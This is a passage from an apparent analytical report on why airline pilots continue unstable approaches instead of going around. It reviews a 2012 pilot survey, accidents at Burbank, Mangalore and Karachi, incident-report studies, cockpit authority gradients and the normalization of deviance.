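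Pilots do see lesser mishaps. IATA counts an event as an accident only if someone dies or repairs cost more than $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. Many hard landings and most deep ones don't meet that definition. These are the events behind the UK ratio of 80 to 100, and a pilot may well remember a few of them as bad landings rather than as warnings about the approach.

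An airline has more evidence than a pilot, but not much more. With 500 landings a day, its crews would continue about 7,000 unstable approaches a year. If 1 in 29,000 of those ended in an accident, the airline would have one every four years. At a rate of 1 in 450,000, it would have one about every 60 years.

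## Do pilots continue because they fear blame?

Fear of blame from their airline is probably not why pilots continue unstable approaches. In the main survey, only about 4 percent of pilots said their company reprimands crews for going around. Pilots who had landed from an unstable approach expected almost as much company support for a go-around as pilots who had gone around. The two groups differed far more in how dangerous they thought the approach was. The survey is weak evidence about causes, though, and it can't show what pilots would do at an airline that punished go-arounds.

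### 2,340 pilots and one approach each

Flight Safety Foundation commissioned the survey from the Presage Group, a consultancy that analyses employees' behaviour. *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) reports that the survey ran online from February to September 2012. Presage invited pilots through social media and through safety staff at airlines and pilot associations, and promised them anonymity. The 2,340 who finished were mostly experienced. Two thirds were captains, and the median pilot had flown 10,000 hours. About a third worked in North America, 28 percent in Europe, 25 percent in Asia and 12 percent in South America.

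Presage asked each pilot to recall one real approach from the past five years that was unstable at or below the gate, and to go back over the minutes before the decision whether to go around. The questions covered the state of the aircraft, the weather, what the crew discussed, how risky the approach seemed and what the pilot expected from the company. Presage hoped this would recover what pilots had thought at the time, rather than reasons they came up with later.

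Pilots who had only gone around described their latest go-around, and pilots who had only continued described their latest landing from an unstable approach. Presage randomly assigned pilots who had done both to describe one or the other. Without random assignment, any difference between the accounts might only reflect that more cautious pilots go around. Random assignment should make the two groups equally cautious, so that any remaining difference comes from the events they describe.

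Blajev and Curtis give the results for all four groups:

| | Only went around | Did both, described a go-around | Did both, described a landing | Only landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all pilots surveyed | 27% | 16% | 36% | 21% |
| Say their company reprimands go-arounds | 3% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Say it reprimands continuing an unstable approach | 46% | 50% | 45% | 43% |
| Expected company support for a go-around (1–6) | 5.25 | 5.06 | 4.95 | 5.03 |
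| Influence of company pressure to land (1–4) | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (1–4) | 1.29 | 1.55 | 1.81 | 1.96 |
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.53 | 4.20 | 2.36 | 2.39 |
| Company supported the decision afterwards (1–6) | 5.47 | 5.17 | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| Company criticized the decision afterwards (1–6) | 1.40 | 1.48 | 2.22 | 2.02 |

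### Blame from the company

Across the whole sample, roughly 100 pilots said their company reprimands go-arounds, and more than ten times as many said it reprimands landing from an unstable approach. As pilots saw it, company discipline already favoured going around. Even if every pilot who described a landing and believed the company reprimands go-arounds had continued for that reason alone, the other 96 percent of the landings would still need a different explanation.

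Besides a formal reprimand, a pilot may dread an awkward talk with the chief pilot. Answers to the broader question about expected support averaged about 5 out of 6 in every group. That average could hide a discontented minority, since a fifth of the pilots could have chosen the lowest score if all the others had chosen the highest. Pilots who had gone around agreed strongly that their company had supported the decision, and they reported hardly any criticism. When companies asked about the descent before the go-around, which a no-fault clause may not cover, few pilots took the questions as criticism.

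Comparing the randomized groups can't show whether a company's attitude to blame affects what its pilots do. Chance decided which event each pilot described, and the questions about reprimands were about the company in general, so both groups should answer them similarly even if fear of blame has a large effect. Comparing pilots who had only gone around with those who had only landed is more informative. Of these, 3 and 4 percent respectively said their company reprimands go-arounds, and expected support averaged 5.25 and 5.03. Fear of the company may therefore play a small part. These same pilots differed by more than 2 points in how risky they judged the approach, about ten times the gap in expected support. But 35 percent of the pilots who had only gone around were based in South America, compared with 2 percent of those who had only landed, so the groups also differed by region.

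The project's reports overstate the reprimand results. Blajev and Curtis list as a finding that pilots who continued thought they were less likely to be reprimanded for it. In their table, the figures are 43 and 45 percent for pilots who described a landing and 46 and 50 percent for those who described a go-around, and neither comparison is statistically significant. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the two groups reported no differences on this point.

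The presentations went further. In *Why are Go Around Policies Ineffective?*, Smith and Curtis said that crews who continued "did not feel they would be reprimanded", and Curtis said in summary that pilots feel there is no disincentive to break the rule. FlightGlobal reported the milder claim that most pilots didn't expect a reprimand for non-compliance. That is narrowly true, since about 46 percent of the sample said their company does reprimand pilots for continuing.

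Such reprimands seem to be rare. Pilots who had continued an unstable approach mostly disagreed both that their company had criticized them and that it had supported them. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) argues that this silence amounts to implicit approval and lets the practice spread. Some companies may not have known about the approaches, because many flight data programmes don't flag an approach that exceeds only one limit.

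### Blame from the other pilot

Pilots rated the influence of company pressure to land at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Peer or professional pressure was somewhat stronger. In the randomized groups, pilots who described a landing rated it at 1.81, compared with 1.55 for those who described a go-around. They also rated commercial pressure, such as schedules and passengers' connections, higher (1.60 compared with 1.43). Both differences are statistically significant, but pilots who landed rated the influence of their own experience much higher than any of these pressures, at 2.68.

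Smith and colleagues found that pilots who continued were also more worried about losing face by calling for a go-around. They felt more pressure from the rest of the crew to land, and were less comfortable challenging a colleague or being challenged. A no-fault policy does little to ease these social pressures because it binds the airline's managers, not the other pilot.

*Dr. Eve Fabre*, a web page by the insurer AXA, describes an experiment that tested this kind of influence. The researchers introduced pilots to a captain and used an invented story to suggest that he liked taking risks. The pilots first decided privately whether to land or go around, then learned the captain's choice and gave a final answer that he would see. The captain chose to land in all but the extremely risky situations, and his choice strongly influenced the pilots when the risk was moderate or high. He had left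 the room by then, so a captain in the next seat could presumably influence them even more.

Rank may matter in the survey too. First officers made up 52 percent of the pilots who had only landed, compared with 34 percent of those who had only gone around. Smith and colleagues suggest that first officers are less willing to take the decision away from the captain. But in the randomized groups, the difference in rank was small and not statistically significant.

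### Perceived risk

In the survey, pilots who described a go-around and pilots who described a landing differed most in how dangerous the instability had seemed. In the randomized groups, those who went around rated it 4.20 out of 6 on average for seeming risky or unmanageable, and those who landed rated it 2.36. Confidence in flying a go-around was high and almost identical (5.29 and 5.34), so pilots who landed do not seem to have been avoiding a manoeuvre they doubted they could fly. They were also no more tired than the pilots who went around.

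The difference in perceived risk probably reflected, in part, a real difference in risk. The go-arounds involved wind shear more often than the landings did (20 percent against 13), as well as a poor view of the runway (19 against 10), a wet, icy or otherwise contaminated runway (12 against 6) and an aircraft off its path (70 against 49). The published results show whether a fault was present but not how large it was, so an aircraft 21 knots too fast counts the same as one 50 knots too fast. Smith, Jamieson and Curtis (2012), in *Why are go-around policies ineffective?*, acknowledge that they did not separate approaches of high objective risk from those of low risk, so some of the pilots who landed may have been right to see little risk.

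Pilots who described a go-around were also more likely to recall someone prompting the crew to go around: 56 percent did, against 13 percent of those who described a landing. This may be the survey's most useful clue about what changes a pilot's mind, but it is partly circular. Someone has to call for a go-around before the crew can fly one, and some pilots may have counted that call as the prompt. A colleague is also more likely to speak up when the approach is plainly bad. Still, fewer than half of the pilots who continued said that they had discussed a go-around.

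Many of the pilots who continued later wished that they hadn't. In the randomized groups:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 6 = strongly agree) | Described a go-around | Described a landing |
|---|---|---|
| We made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| We should not have made the decision we did | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| We went around, or took the risk of landing, needlessly | 1.84 | 3.26 |

Pilots tended to agree that these landings had been normal and to disagree that they had been hard or off the centreline. Even so, 43 percent said the event had changed their views on flying unstable approaches, compared with 21 percent of pilots who had gone around.

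Pilots mostly described an approach that had seemed manageable at the time and that they judged more harshly afterwards. If they had continued because they feared blame from their company, they would probably have defended the landing as forced on them. But pilots who have just admitted breaking a rule may overstate their regret in a safety survey sponsored by Flight Safety Foundation.

### The nine kinds of awareness

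Presage attributes the difference in perceived risk to "situational awareness", a pilot's grasp of what is happening and what may happen next. It divides this into nine kinds and uses the pilots' answers to score each from 1 to 6. The scores below are for the randomized groups.

| Kind | What it covers | Go-around | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Reading the instruments | 4.36 | 3.28 |
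| Affective | A gut feeling for threats | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Compensatory | Knowing how and when to correct | 3.28 | 2.43 |
| Critical | Using experience to judge what is normal | 4.28 | 3.90 |
| Anticipatory | Seeing threats as they develop | 3.74 | 3.37 |
| Relational | Working with the other pilot to stay safe | 4.49 | 4.24 |
| Hierarchical | Knowing the procedures and their order | 4.42 | 4.19 |
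| Environmental | Company support for safety | 5.08 | 5.05 |
| Task-empirical | Knowing the aircraft's limits | 4.72 | 4.77 |

Flight Safety Foundation published an example of how the nine kinds of awareness work together. A jet is stable as it passes the gate, but turbulence and a wind shift then push it 21 knots above its reference speed and increase its descent rate to more than 1,100 feet per minute. The pilot feels that something is wrong, and the instruments and past experience confirm it. The pilot then compares the numbers with the aircraft's limits and considers whether a correction would work in time. The crew agreed earlier to go around if the approach became unstable, the pilot knows the procedure, and the company will back the decision. The pilot therefore judges the risk unmanageable and calls for a go-around. In reality these steps overlap and affect one another, and according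 to the same publication, a lapse in one kind of awareness quickly weakens the others.

According to the project's reports, pilots who continued scored lower on all nine measures. This is true when all four groups are included, but in the randomized groups only seven of the differences are statistically significant. Company support for safety, one of the two exceptions, also has the highest score of the nine in both groups, which is further evidence that fear of the company is not the main cause.

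Some of these scores only loosely measure awareness. Blajev and Curtis read the low functional score as a sign that pilots who continued were more tolerant of deviations. A pilot can notice that the aircraft is 15 knots fast and decide that it doesn't matter. If so, the remedy would be to persuade pilots that the deviation is dangerous, or to change the limit, rather than to help them notice it. The same survey asked pilots when they personally would go around, and many chose looser limits than the official ones.

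Using only the psychological answers, Presage's model correctly classified pilots' accounts as landings or go-arounds about 85 percent of the time (88 percent for landings and 82 percent for go-arounds). Smith and colleagues compare this with a 50 percent chance level. The model also did much better than guessing "landing" every time, which would have been right for the 57 percent of accounts that were of landings. Curtis gives 86 percent for the psychological answers. Two other models did barely better than guessing: one that used only the faults in the approach (60 percent) and one that used only outside conditions, such as weather and late instructions from controllers (61 percent).

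These figures are less impressive than they look, because the model sorted accounts of decisions that pilots had already made rather than forecasting what a crew would do at 500 feet. Some of the psychological questions are also very close to the decision itself. For instance, a pilot who remembers expecting to go around probably did.

### Randomized to a memory

Presage randomly chose which past event a pilot would describe, but not which approach the pilot had flown, how bad it was or what the other pilot said. The design can therefore show that remembered go-arounds felt more dangerous than remembered landings, including among pilots who had done both, but not that feeling less danger caused anyone to land. A pilot intent on landing may stop looking for danger, which would make the low sense of risk partly a result of continuing the approach. *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup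 in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) reviews one such tendency, staying with a task after priorities have changed.

Hindsight probably widened the gap. The events were two to three years old on average. Pilots who had landed knew that nothing terrible had happened, which makes an approach seem safer in memory. Pilots who had gone around never found out how the landing would have turned out, and had a reason to remember the approach as dangerous, since the danger justified the go-around. Smith and colleagues considered whether pilots were rationalizing and saw little sign of it, because the reasons pilots gave in hindsight matched their accounts of the event. But pilots gave both in the same survey, long after they knew the outcome, so the two would probably match even if they were rationalizing.

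The random assignment also looks odd. In the sample, 36 percent of pilots described a landing and 16 percent described a go-around. Presage may have planned that imbalance, but the two groups also differ by region. Pilots based in Asia made up 27 percent of those describing a go-around and 14 percent of those describing a landing, while for South America the shares were 2 and 11 percent. Chance would almost never produce such gaps in groups of this size. More pilots may have abandoned the survey after one of the two assignments, or Presage may have changed the proportions as it recruited in different regions. The result on perceived risk probably still holds, because the two groups that described go-arounds had similar risk ratings despite very different regional mixes, and the two that described landings had nearly identical ratings.

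The pilots also chose whether to take part, and about a third of those approached finished the survey. Some invitations came through airlines' own safety staff, and a pilot who distrusts management might well ignore one even if it promised anonymity. But this bias would have to be very large to reverse the result. If 4 percent of the third who finished believed that their company reprimands go-arounds, about three quarters of the others would have to believe it for the overall share to reach half.

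Less obviously, the survey also misses unstable approaches that pilots did not notice or remember. At the usual rates, a crew member who flies 500 approaches a year would land from nearly 100 unstable ones in five years. Yet 27 percent of the sample reported none in that time, and about three quarters of the events this group described were on short-haul flights, where pilots land often. Some of these pilots may work for unusually careful airlines, and some may have chosen not to report such landings. Many had probably landed from approaches that flight-recorder data would show were unstable, without thinking of them as unstable. Fear of blame can't explain those landings, and the survey can't explain them either because it covers only approaches that pilots recognized as unstable.

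Presage also has a commercial interest in its model. Presage Group's *Aviation Client Case Study* (2025) describes a project at Virgin Australia, agreed in 2024, that uses the same nine kinds of awareness. Again, pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed in awareness, and the other findings include "crews supported in decisions". These findings would fit the 2012 results, but the case study is promotional and gives no figures.

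### Airlines without protection

Laboratory experiments can change the consequences of a decision, while surveys can only ask pilots what they remember. In *Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots*, volunteers doing a simplified landing task made riskier decisions when they had a financial incentive, especially when the situation was uncertain. *The effects of emotion on pilot decision-making* describes two small experiments, with 12 and 6 participants, based on the related idea that people are more likely to continue if going around has unpleasant consequences. A simplified task is very different from landing an airliner, but the effect of the financial incentive makes it plausible that an airline that penalized go-arounds would get fewer of them.

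The survey can't test this because it did not compare airlines that protect their pilots with airlines that don't. Flight Safety Foundation has said that many airlines have robust policies and monitor compliance while many others do not, but the published results don't separate pilots from the two groups. Most respondents already expected their company's support, and we don't know how many expected it because of a no-fault policy. If these policies are why so few pilots expect a reprimand, an airline that dropped its policy as unnecessary could bring the fear back.

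## Why do crews keep going once an approach has gone wrong?

Most crews that continue seem to have committed themselves to landing, and trying to rescue the approach leaves them little attention for reconsidering that decision. In several accidents the other pilot saw the danger but objected too weakly to change the captain's mind. Experience also discourages crews from following the go-around rule, because nearly every landing from an unstable approach ends well. The accident reports fit this account but can't show how much each cause matters, and the few attempts to measure that have used small or unrepresentative samples.

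### Burbank, 2000

On 5 March 2000, Southwest Airlines flight 1455, a Boeing 737-300, left Las Vegas for Burbank, California, more than two hours late. Both pilots survived the accident, so the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could compare the recordings with their explanations. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Brief* (2002) reports that a controller told the crew to keep at least 230 knots so the jet would fit between two other aircraft, and then to stay at or above 3,000 feet until Van Nuys. The final descent began only about three nautical miles from the runway, so the jet had to descend at seven degrees, about twice the normal angle, to touch down in the right place.

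The jet came down at 182 to 200 knots, against a target speed of 138, and at about 2,200 feet per minute. An automatic warning sounded for the last 35 seconds, first "sink rate" and then "pull up". The captain, who was flying, asked for more flap and added, "just put it down." He then asked for the last stage of flap, although he knew the flaps would not extend that far at such a speed, and said, "It won't go, I know that. It's all right."

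The first officer made none of the required calls about height, speed or sink rate, but pointed at his airspeed indicator instead. He later told investigators that he had heard both warnings but believed the captain was correcting, and that he thought the approach was stable. The captain admitted that at 500 feet he was too fast to be "in the slot", the airline's term for a stable approach. He also knew when the airline expected a go-around. He said he had become "fixated on the runway" and could not explain why he had not gone around.

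The jet touched down at 182 knots, broke through a fence and a wall, and stopped in a city street near a gas station. Two passengers had serious injuries and 42 people had minor ones. NTSB (2002) concluded that by the end of the approach, a go-around was the only safe option left.

### Mangalore, 2010

Air India Express flight 812, a Boeing 737-800 from Dubai, reached Mangalore in India just after six in the morning on 22 May 2010. Gokhale (2010), who headed the official inquiry, found in *Report on Accident to Air India Express Boeing 737-800 Aircraft VT-AXV* that the captain had slept through the first 1 hour and 40 minutes of the two-hour cockpit recording. A radar outage then delayed the descent. The crew did not plan for the delay, and the jet arrived on final approach at almost twice the normal height.

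The first officer said that they were too high. "Oh my God," the captain replied, and he disconnected the autopilot and steepened the descent. The first officer then raised a go-around three times:

| Before the wheels first touched | First officer's call | The aircraft at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 48 seconds | "Go around?" | Passing 1,925 feet, descending at about 2,900 feet per minute |
| 35 seconds | "Go around, Captain", then "Unstabilised" | At roughly 1,500 feet, with a "sink rate" warning sounding |
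| 3 seconds | "Go around, Captain", on the tower's radio frequency | Floating a few feet above the runway |

The first call came before the jet reached the 1,000-foot gate, but it was a question, in what Gokhale calls "a mild querying tone". The captain replied that they had followed the wrong guidance signal. When the tower asked whether the jet was established on the approach, he prompted the first officer to say it was.

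At 500 feet the jet was flying at 164 knots, against a reference speed of 139, and descending at about 3,300 feet per minute with its engines at idle. It settled on the runway 5,200 feet from the start, with about 2,800 feet left. The captain selected reverse thrust and braked, then tried to take off again, which Boeing's procedures forbid once the reversers are out. The jet ran off the end of the runway and fell into a gorge, killing 158 of the 166 people on board.

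### Karachi, 2020

Ten years later to the day, Pakistan International Airlines flight 8303, an Airbus A320, approached Karachi much too high. Pakistan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board reported in its preliminary findings that the controller twice advised the crew to discontinue the approach. The crew continued, and at about 1,700 feet they raised the landing gear, which they had lowered early.

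At 500 feet, the aircraft was flying at 220 knots and descending at 2,000 feet per minute with its wheels up, while alerts sounded for its speed, landing gear and proximity to the ground. It landed on its engines and scraped along the runway. The crew then went around, but both engines failed, and the aircraft crashed into houses as they tried to return. The crash killed 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground.

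### Farnborough, 2025

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch describes a less serious case in a short record based largely on what the commander reported (AAIB, 2026). On 11 December 2025, a Gulfstream G600 business jet was approaching Farnborough in clear daylight. The pilots had left the navigation system on the wrong source, so the autopilot did not pick up the glideslope, and the pilot took over by hand. At 700 feet the automatic throttle added power, and by the time the crew had disconnected it, at 400 feet, the jet was 40 knots above its reference speed.

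The pilot noticed the excess speed and decided to land at the very start of the runway to leave as much room as possible for stopping. The wheels touched down 196 feet before the threshold. The decision was sensible in one respect, but it changed only how the pilot would land, and trying to avoid running off the far end created a risk of landing short.

### Staying with the plan

Psychologists call this plan continuation bias, the tendency to carry on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to require a different one. Judith Orasanu of NASA and two colleagues described it in 2001, after re-examining decision errors in US airline accidents that the NTSB had studied. The most common error was continuing with the original plan despite signs that it no longer suited the situation. The researchers pointed to ambiguous or gradual signs, crews who underestimated the risk, and competing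 goals such as arriving on time.

Ben Berman and Key Dismukes, also of NASA, found the same tendency in *Pressing the Approach* (2006), a review of 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000. They think it is mostly unconscious. The Burbank accident, one of their cases, supports this view because the captain said afterwards that the approach had been outside the limits and that he didn't know why he had continued.

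However, accident reviews are a poor way to measure the bias. Any crew that crashes while landing from an unstable approach has continued it, so a researcher who studies such accidents will find continuation whether the bias is strong or weak. The term can also name the behaviour without explaining it. A captain who says "it's all right" may have failed to reconsider, or may have reconsidered briefly and wrongly judged that the landing would work. Pilots who had landed gave low risk ratings in the 2012 survey, which is consistent with either explanation.

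What crews do before an approach goes wrong is more telling evidence. Pilots normally set a selector on the instrument panel to the height they will climb to if they go around. At Mangalore it should have read 2,200 feet, but Gokhale found that the crew had left it at zero. Their briefing was also incomplete. To go around, the crew would have had to improvise a new plan within seconds while already carrying out their plan to land.

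William Curtis, who helped run the 2012 survey, drew a similar contrast. He told Laboda (2020), in *Why Go Around?*, that pilots who went around had briefed more on possible threats and made the decision more jointly: "They were ready for a go-around." Briefing may not be the cause, though, because crews probably brief more thoroughly when they expect trouble, and those approaches are also the most likely to need a go-around.

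### Too busy to reconsider

The worse the approach, the less time the crew has to judge it. On a normal descent, a jet takes about 40 seconds to get from 1,000 to 500 feet. At the Burbank flight's average rate of descent it took 14 seconds, and at the rate Boeing calculated for the Mangalore flight it would take nine. In the 90 seconds before the Burbank flight touched down, the captain called for the landing gear and five successive flap settings, and the tower cleared the flight to land. The first officer moved the flaps, answered the tower and, by his own account, looked mainly outside.

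Pilots under this sort of load may not hear a warning at all. Frédéric Dehais and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 28 general aviation pilots, who each flew two simulated landings, one with wind shear. An alarm sounded during both. All 28 pilots noticed it in the easier landing, but 11 (39 percent) did not report it or react properly in the one with wind shear. Few pilots who had already heard the alarm in the easier landing missed it with wind shear, so familiarity with an alarm seems to help.

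The participants were not airline crews, and each flew without a second pilot to notice what they missed. Still, the result makes the Burbank captain's account easier to believe. He remembered hearing "sink rate" but no other warning, though "pull up" had sounded repeatedly in the last 15 seconds. Without that result, an investigator might assume he had chosen to ignore the "pull up" warning.

Missed warnings can't be the whole explanation, because the first officer heard both and still let the approach continue. The captain at Mangalore was also still hearing some things, since he responded to the tower within a few seconds while the warnings were sounding. Some pilots hear a warning and decide that it doesn't apply. Southwest's manual allowed crews to treat a ground proximity warning as only cautionary in daylight and good weather if they could see that there was no hazard. That is a reasonable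 way to judge whether the aircraft will hit a hill, but it is less reasonable when the aircraft is descending too fast to land.

Gokhale thought the captain at Mangalore was probably also suffering from sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking from deep sleep, at an hour when the body is least alert. The evidence is circumstantial, but sleep inertia would explain why a pilot with more than 10,000 hours made basic errors from the start of the descent.

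### Rank in the cockpit

A second pilot is supposed to protect against this, since the pilot monitoring has more attention to spare. At Mangalore the first officer saw the problem in good time and named it correctly. Gokhale attributed the failure to a steep "authority gradient", a large difference in perceived authority between the two pilots. Colleagues described the captain as friendly but inclined to think he was always right. The first officer repeated his advice but never took the controls.

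Gokhale suggests that the first officer held back because the airline's instructions were ambiguous about whether a co-pilot could begin a go-around himself. He may have believed he was entitled only to advise one. Timidity would be too simple an explanation, because he was known for following procedures strictly and had complained to management in writing about another foreign captain.

Because Mangalore's runway sits on a hilltop, the airline let only captains land there. This precaution put the more experienced pilot at the controls, but it may have made matters worse, because the junior pilot was always the one who would have to challenge the landing. This first officer had flown to Mangalore 66 times, while the captain had landed there 16 times.

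The same airline had a similar accident in August 2020 at Kozhikode, another hilltop airport. According to the journalist Phadnis, the official investigation again found that the captain had continued an unstable approach even though the co-pilot called for a go-around. The aircraft landed about halfway down the runway.

In Eve Fabre's experiment, knowing that the captain had chosen to land strongly influenced other pilots, which suggests that rank can change what a junior pilot thinks as well as what he or she is willing to say. This may have happened at Burbank, where the first officer was worried about the speed over the ground but kept this to himself and assumed that the captain had it under control. Colleagues called the captain mild and easy to get along with, so a first officer can defer to rank even when the captain isn't overbearing.

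### Traffic, delays and money

The Burbank flight was late and was following another Southwest jet that the crew could see, either of which may have encouraged them to land. The best-known evidence for such effects comes from a 1999 study of thunderstorms by Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who matched radar tracks of aircraft arriving at Dallas/Fort Worth with weather data. In about two thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters with storms, the pilots flew through the storm rather than around it. They were more likely to do so close to the airport, after dark, when following another aircraft, and when more than 15 minutes late.

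A crew can learn about conditions from the aircraft ahead, because it has just flown through the same air. Its safe landing is much weaker evidence that the crew's own unstable approach will end safely. The jet ahead at Burbank may have landed without trouble because it had slowed down sooner. Rhoda and Pawlak could not show that lateness itself made pilots bolder, because the flights they compared differed in other ways. For example, storms that delay flights also leave fewer clear routes.

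A crew may continue an unstable approach even when it isn't running late. The Mangalore flight left Dubai nine minutes early and touched down about 25 minutes before its scheduled arrival. The crew may have wanted the flight to be over after a night of flying. Several of the airline's pilots told the inquiry that they felt this way on overnight return trips.

Controllers can matter more directly, by making the approach difficult. The Burbank captain blamed the speed instruction and a tailwind for his excess speed. The NTSB compared his flight, 1455, with 16 aircraft that controllers had directed from the same side of the airport on two later days. Twelve of them joined the final approach between 9 and 15 nautical miles from the runway, while flight 1455 had joined it at about eight. But the approach clearance had cancelled the speed instruction, so the crew were free to slow down, and they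 could still go around.

Financial incentives are the explanation with the clearest experimental support. In the simplified landing task run by Mickaël Causse, Dehais and colleagues, a financial incentive led volunteers to take more risks. The researchers also used a brain scanner in one small experiment, where the incentive was associated with less activity in a region that people use for deliberate reasoning.

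But the participants stood to lose their own money, whereas an airline pilot usually loses no pay by going around, and the airline pays for the fuel and the delay. The experiments show that a personal cost can distort the decision, but not that most airline pilots face one.

### Which causes stand out in incident reports?

Ross and Tomko (2021), in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, tried to find out which of these plausible causes separate the crews that land from those that go around. They searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database to which crews send accounts of incidents, and found 444 airline reports of unstable approaches from 2012 to 2016. They removed unsuitable reports and drew a random sample of 95. Just over 63 percent of the sampled approaches had ended in a landing.

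They then tested whether nine human factors coded in the reports predicted the outcome. Taken together, the factors did not do so to a statistically significant degree. The model sorted about 67 percent of the reports correctly, hardly better than the 63 percent it would have achieved by guessing "landing" each time. Some of the results were:

| Factor coded in the report | Odds of a landing, relative to reports without it | 95% confidence interval |
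|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 2.91 | 0.95–8.91 |
| Workload | 1.72 | 0.62–4.76 |
| Fatigue | 1.08 | 0.27–4.26 |
| Communication breakdown | 0.81 | 0.27–2.44 |
| Time pressure | 0.76 | 0.19–3.12 |

These results don't rule out an effect of workload or time pressure. The intervals are so wide that time pressure could triple the odds of a landing or cut them by four fifths. The codes record only whether a factor was present, so a slightly busy crew counts the same as an overwhelmed one. The reports are also far from typical, since 37 percent of them describe a go-around, compared with about 3 percent of unstable approaches in flight data.

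Only situational awareness came close to statistical significance, which agrees with the 2012 survey. But the category is broad, and a crew or analyst who knows that an approach ended in a bad landing may be more likely to say the pilots had lost track of the situation.

### Crews that recover

Most crews who continue an unstable approach do bring the aircraft under control, so the accidents are misleading in that respect. Kaya, Stallard and colleagues (2025) examined how crews do this in *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation*, a study led from Cranfield University. They started with 6,461 safety reports of unstable approaches at one airline from 2012 to 2023, and narrowed these to 195 arrivals on a single runway at London Gatwick, all by Airbus A319s and A320s.

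The airline set speed limits at two gates. At 1,000 feet an aircraft could be up to 30 knots above its approach speed, and at 500 feet no more than 10 above or 5 below. Crews followed the procedure in 143 of the 195 cases, including 43 in which they went around before they had to. In the other 52, they landed when they should have gone around or went around too late. In the largest group of violations, 37 cases, crews missed the upper gate, met the lower one and landed. Another 24 crews that missed the upper gate went around before the lower one. All 195 flights ended safely, with two landings described as slightly firm.

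Kaya and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which treats success and failure as products of the same everyday adjustments. They divided the approach into 21 functions, such as controlling speed, setting the flaps and talking to controllers. For each report, they noted which functions had happened early, late or imprecisely, and whether this had disturbed other functions or been absorbed. They also interviewed seven specialists, most of them pilots.

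Speed, flaps, the flight path and communication with controllers varied most. In one case, the pilots' electronic documents failed and they received an unusually early landing clearance. This distracted them from slowing down, and they went around. In another, the autopilot disengaged, the captain took control, and a clear exchange of roles helped the crew correct the path and land. One pilot considered a go-around but felt in control, thought the view outside looked normal, and was confused by a warning. That crew landed within the rules, but the pilot's reasoning resembles the Burbank captain's.

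Most of the study's evidence about recovery is thin, because pilots filed the reports to describe what went wrong and often wrote little about how they corrected it. Kaya and colleagues therefore say further research is needed to establish which skills let a crew regain a stable approach. The 52 violations in 195 cases also don't give a compliance rate, because crews that recovered easily or preferred not to admit a violation may never have filed a report.

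### When nothing bad follows

A crew that misses the upper gate, recovers by 500 feet and lands smoothly has broken a rule and got a good result. After results like this, people can come to accept the violation as normal, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite known trouble with the rubber seals in its booster rockets. After earlier flights, engineers had found seal damage that the design did not allow for. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and they came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. On the cold morning of the Challenger launch, a seal failed and all seven astronauts died.

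Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers gradually changed their view of what was normal, until they no longer saw a warning in something that should have stopped a launch. They did not knowingly gamble with lives. Similarly, a pilot might feel uncomfortable the first time they land from an approach flown 15 knots too fast, but after twenty such landings, that speed may seem normal for a busy airport.

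Even a long record of safe landings from unstable approaches cannot show a pilot whether the habit is fairly safe or very dangerous. When something has not happened in a number of independent trials, statisticians estimate its highest plausible risk by dividing three by that number. A pilot with 680 uneventful landings from unstable approaches can therefore rule out only a risk much above 1 in 227, which is over a hundred times the deliberately high estimate of 1 in 29,000 for an accident.

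The comparison with NASA is imperfect, because NASA's engineers examined the damaged seals and argued about them in meetings, while a pilot who lands from a mildly unstable approach often hears nothing more about it. This may make the drift easier, since nobody has to defend it. The drift can also spread among pilots, as first officers watch what captains accept and later become captains.

The evidence that this happens among pilots is suggestive but indirect. In the 2012 survey, many pilots gave personal limits looser than the official ones, as one would expect if they had learned from experience to discount the rule. But they might have held those views from the start, or learned correctly that small deviations near the upper gate do little harm. A direct test would use flight data to track individual pilots and see whether each uneventful landing from an unstable approach made them more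 likely to continue the next one.

### Where a promise of no blame could help

Fear of blame did have a basis at Mangalore. The airline called pilots in for counselling if they touched down harder than 1.65 g, although the manufacturer's limit was 2.1 g. Two months before the accident, it had counselled the captain about a 1.9 g landing. His colleagues said that his first officer had flown that landing and that the counselling had upset the captain. Other pilots told the inquiry that counselling could harm their careers, and it sometimes appeared on crew schedules where colleagues could see it. Pilots also had to file an incident report after a go-around.

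Gokhale nevertheless doubted that the prospect of a report had influenced the captain, because even if the captain had stopped on the runway, the flight recordings would have revealed the violations and brought another reprimand. But the airline took about three weeks to analyse its recordings, and a tired pilot might care more about a certain report that day than a probable reprimand weeks later. Still, nothing the captain said during the approach suggests that he was considering either.

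A promise of no blame works only on a pilot who is thinking about consequences, so it can do little for one who doesn't hear the warning or notice there is a decision to make. It may help pilots who worry about delay or cost, if they expect managers to hold these against them. To help a cautious first officer, the promise would have to cover taking the controls from a captain who won't respond, and the manual would have to say plainly that first officers may do so. Even then, the first officer would face the captain's displeasure immediately and get the airline's support only later.

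The no-fault promise could indirectly reduce normalization or make it worse. If the promise also protects crews who report that they landed from an unstable approach, the airline can learn about landings that its flight data programme misses, and tell the pilots how close they came to the limits of safety. But if the airline never discusses the landings with them, the protection gives them one more reason to regard such approaches as normal.

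## Are the go-around criteria too strict?

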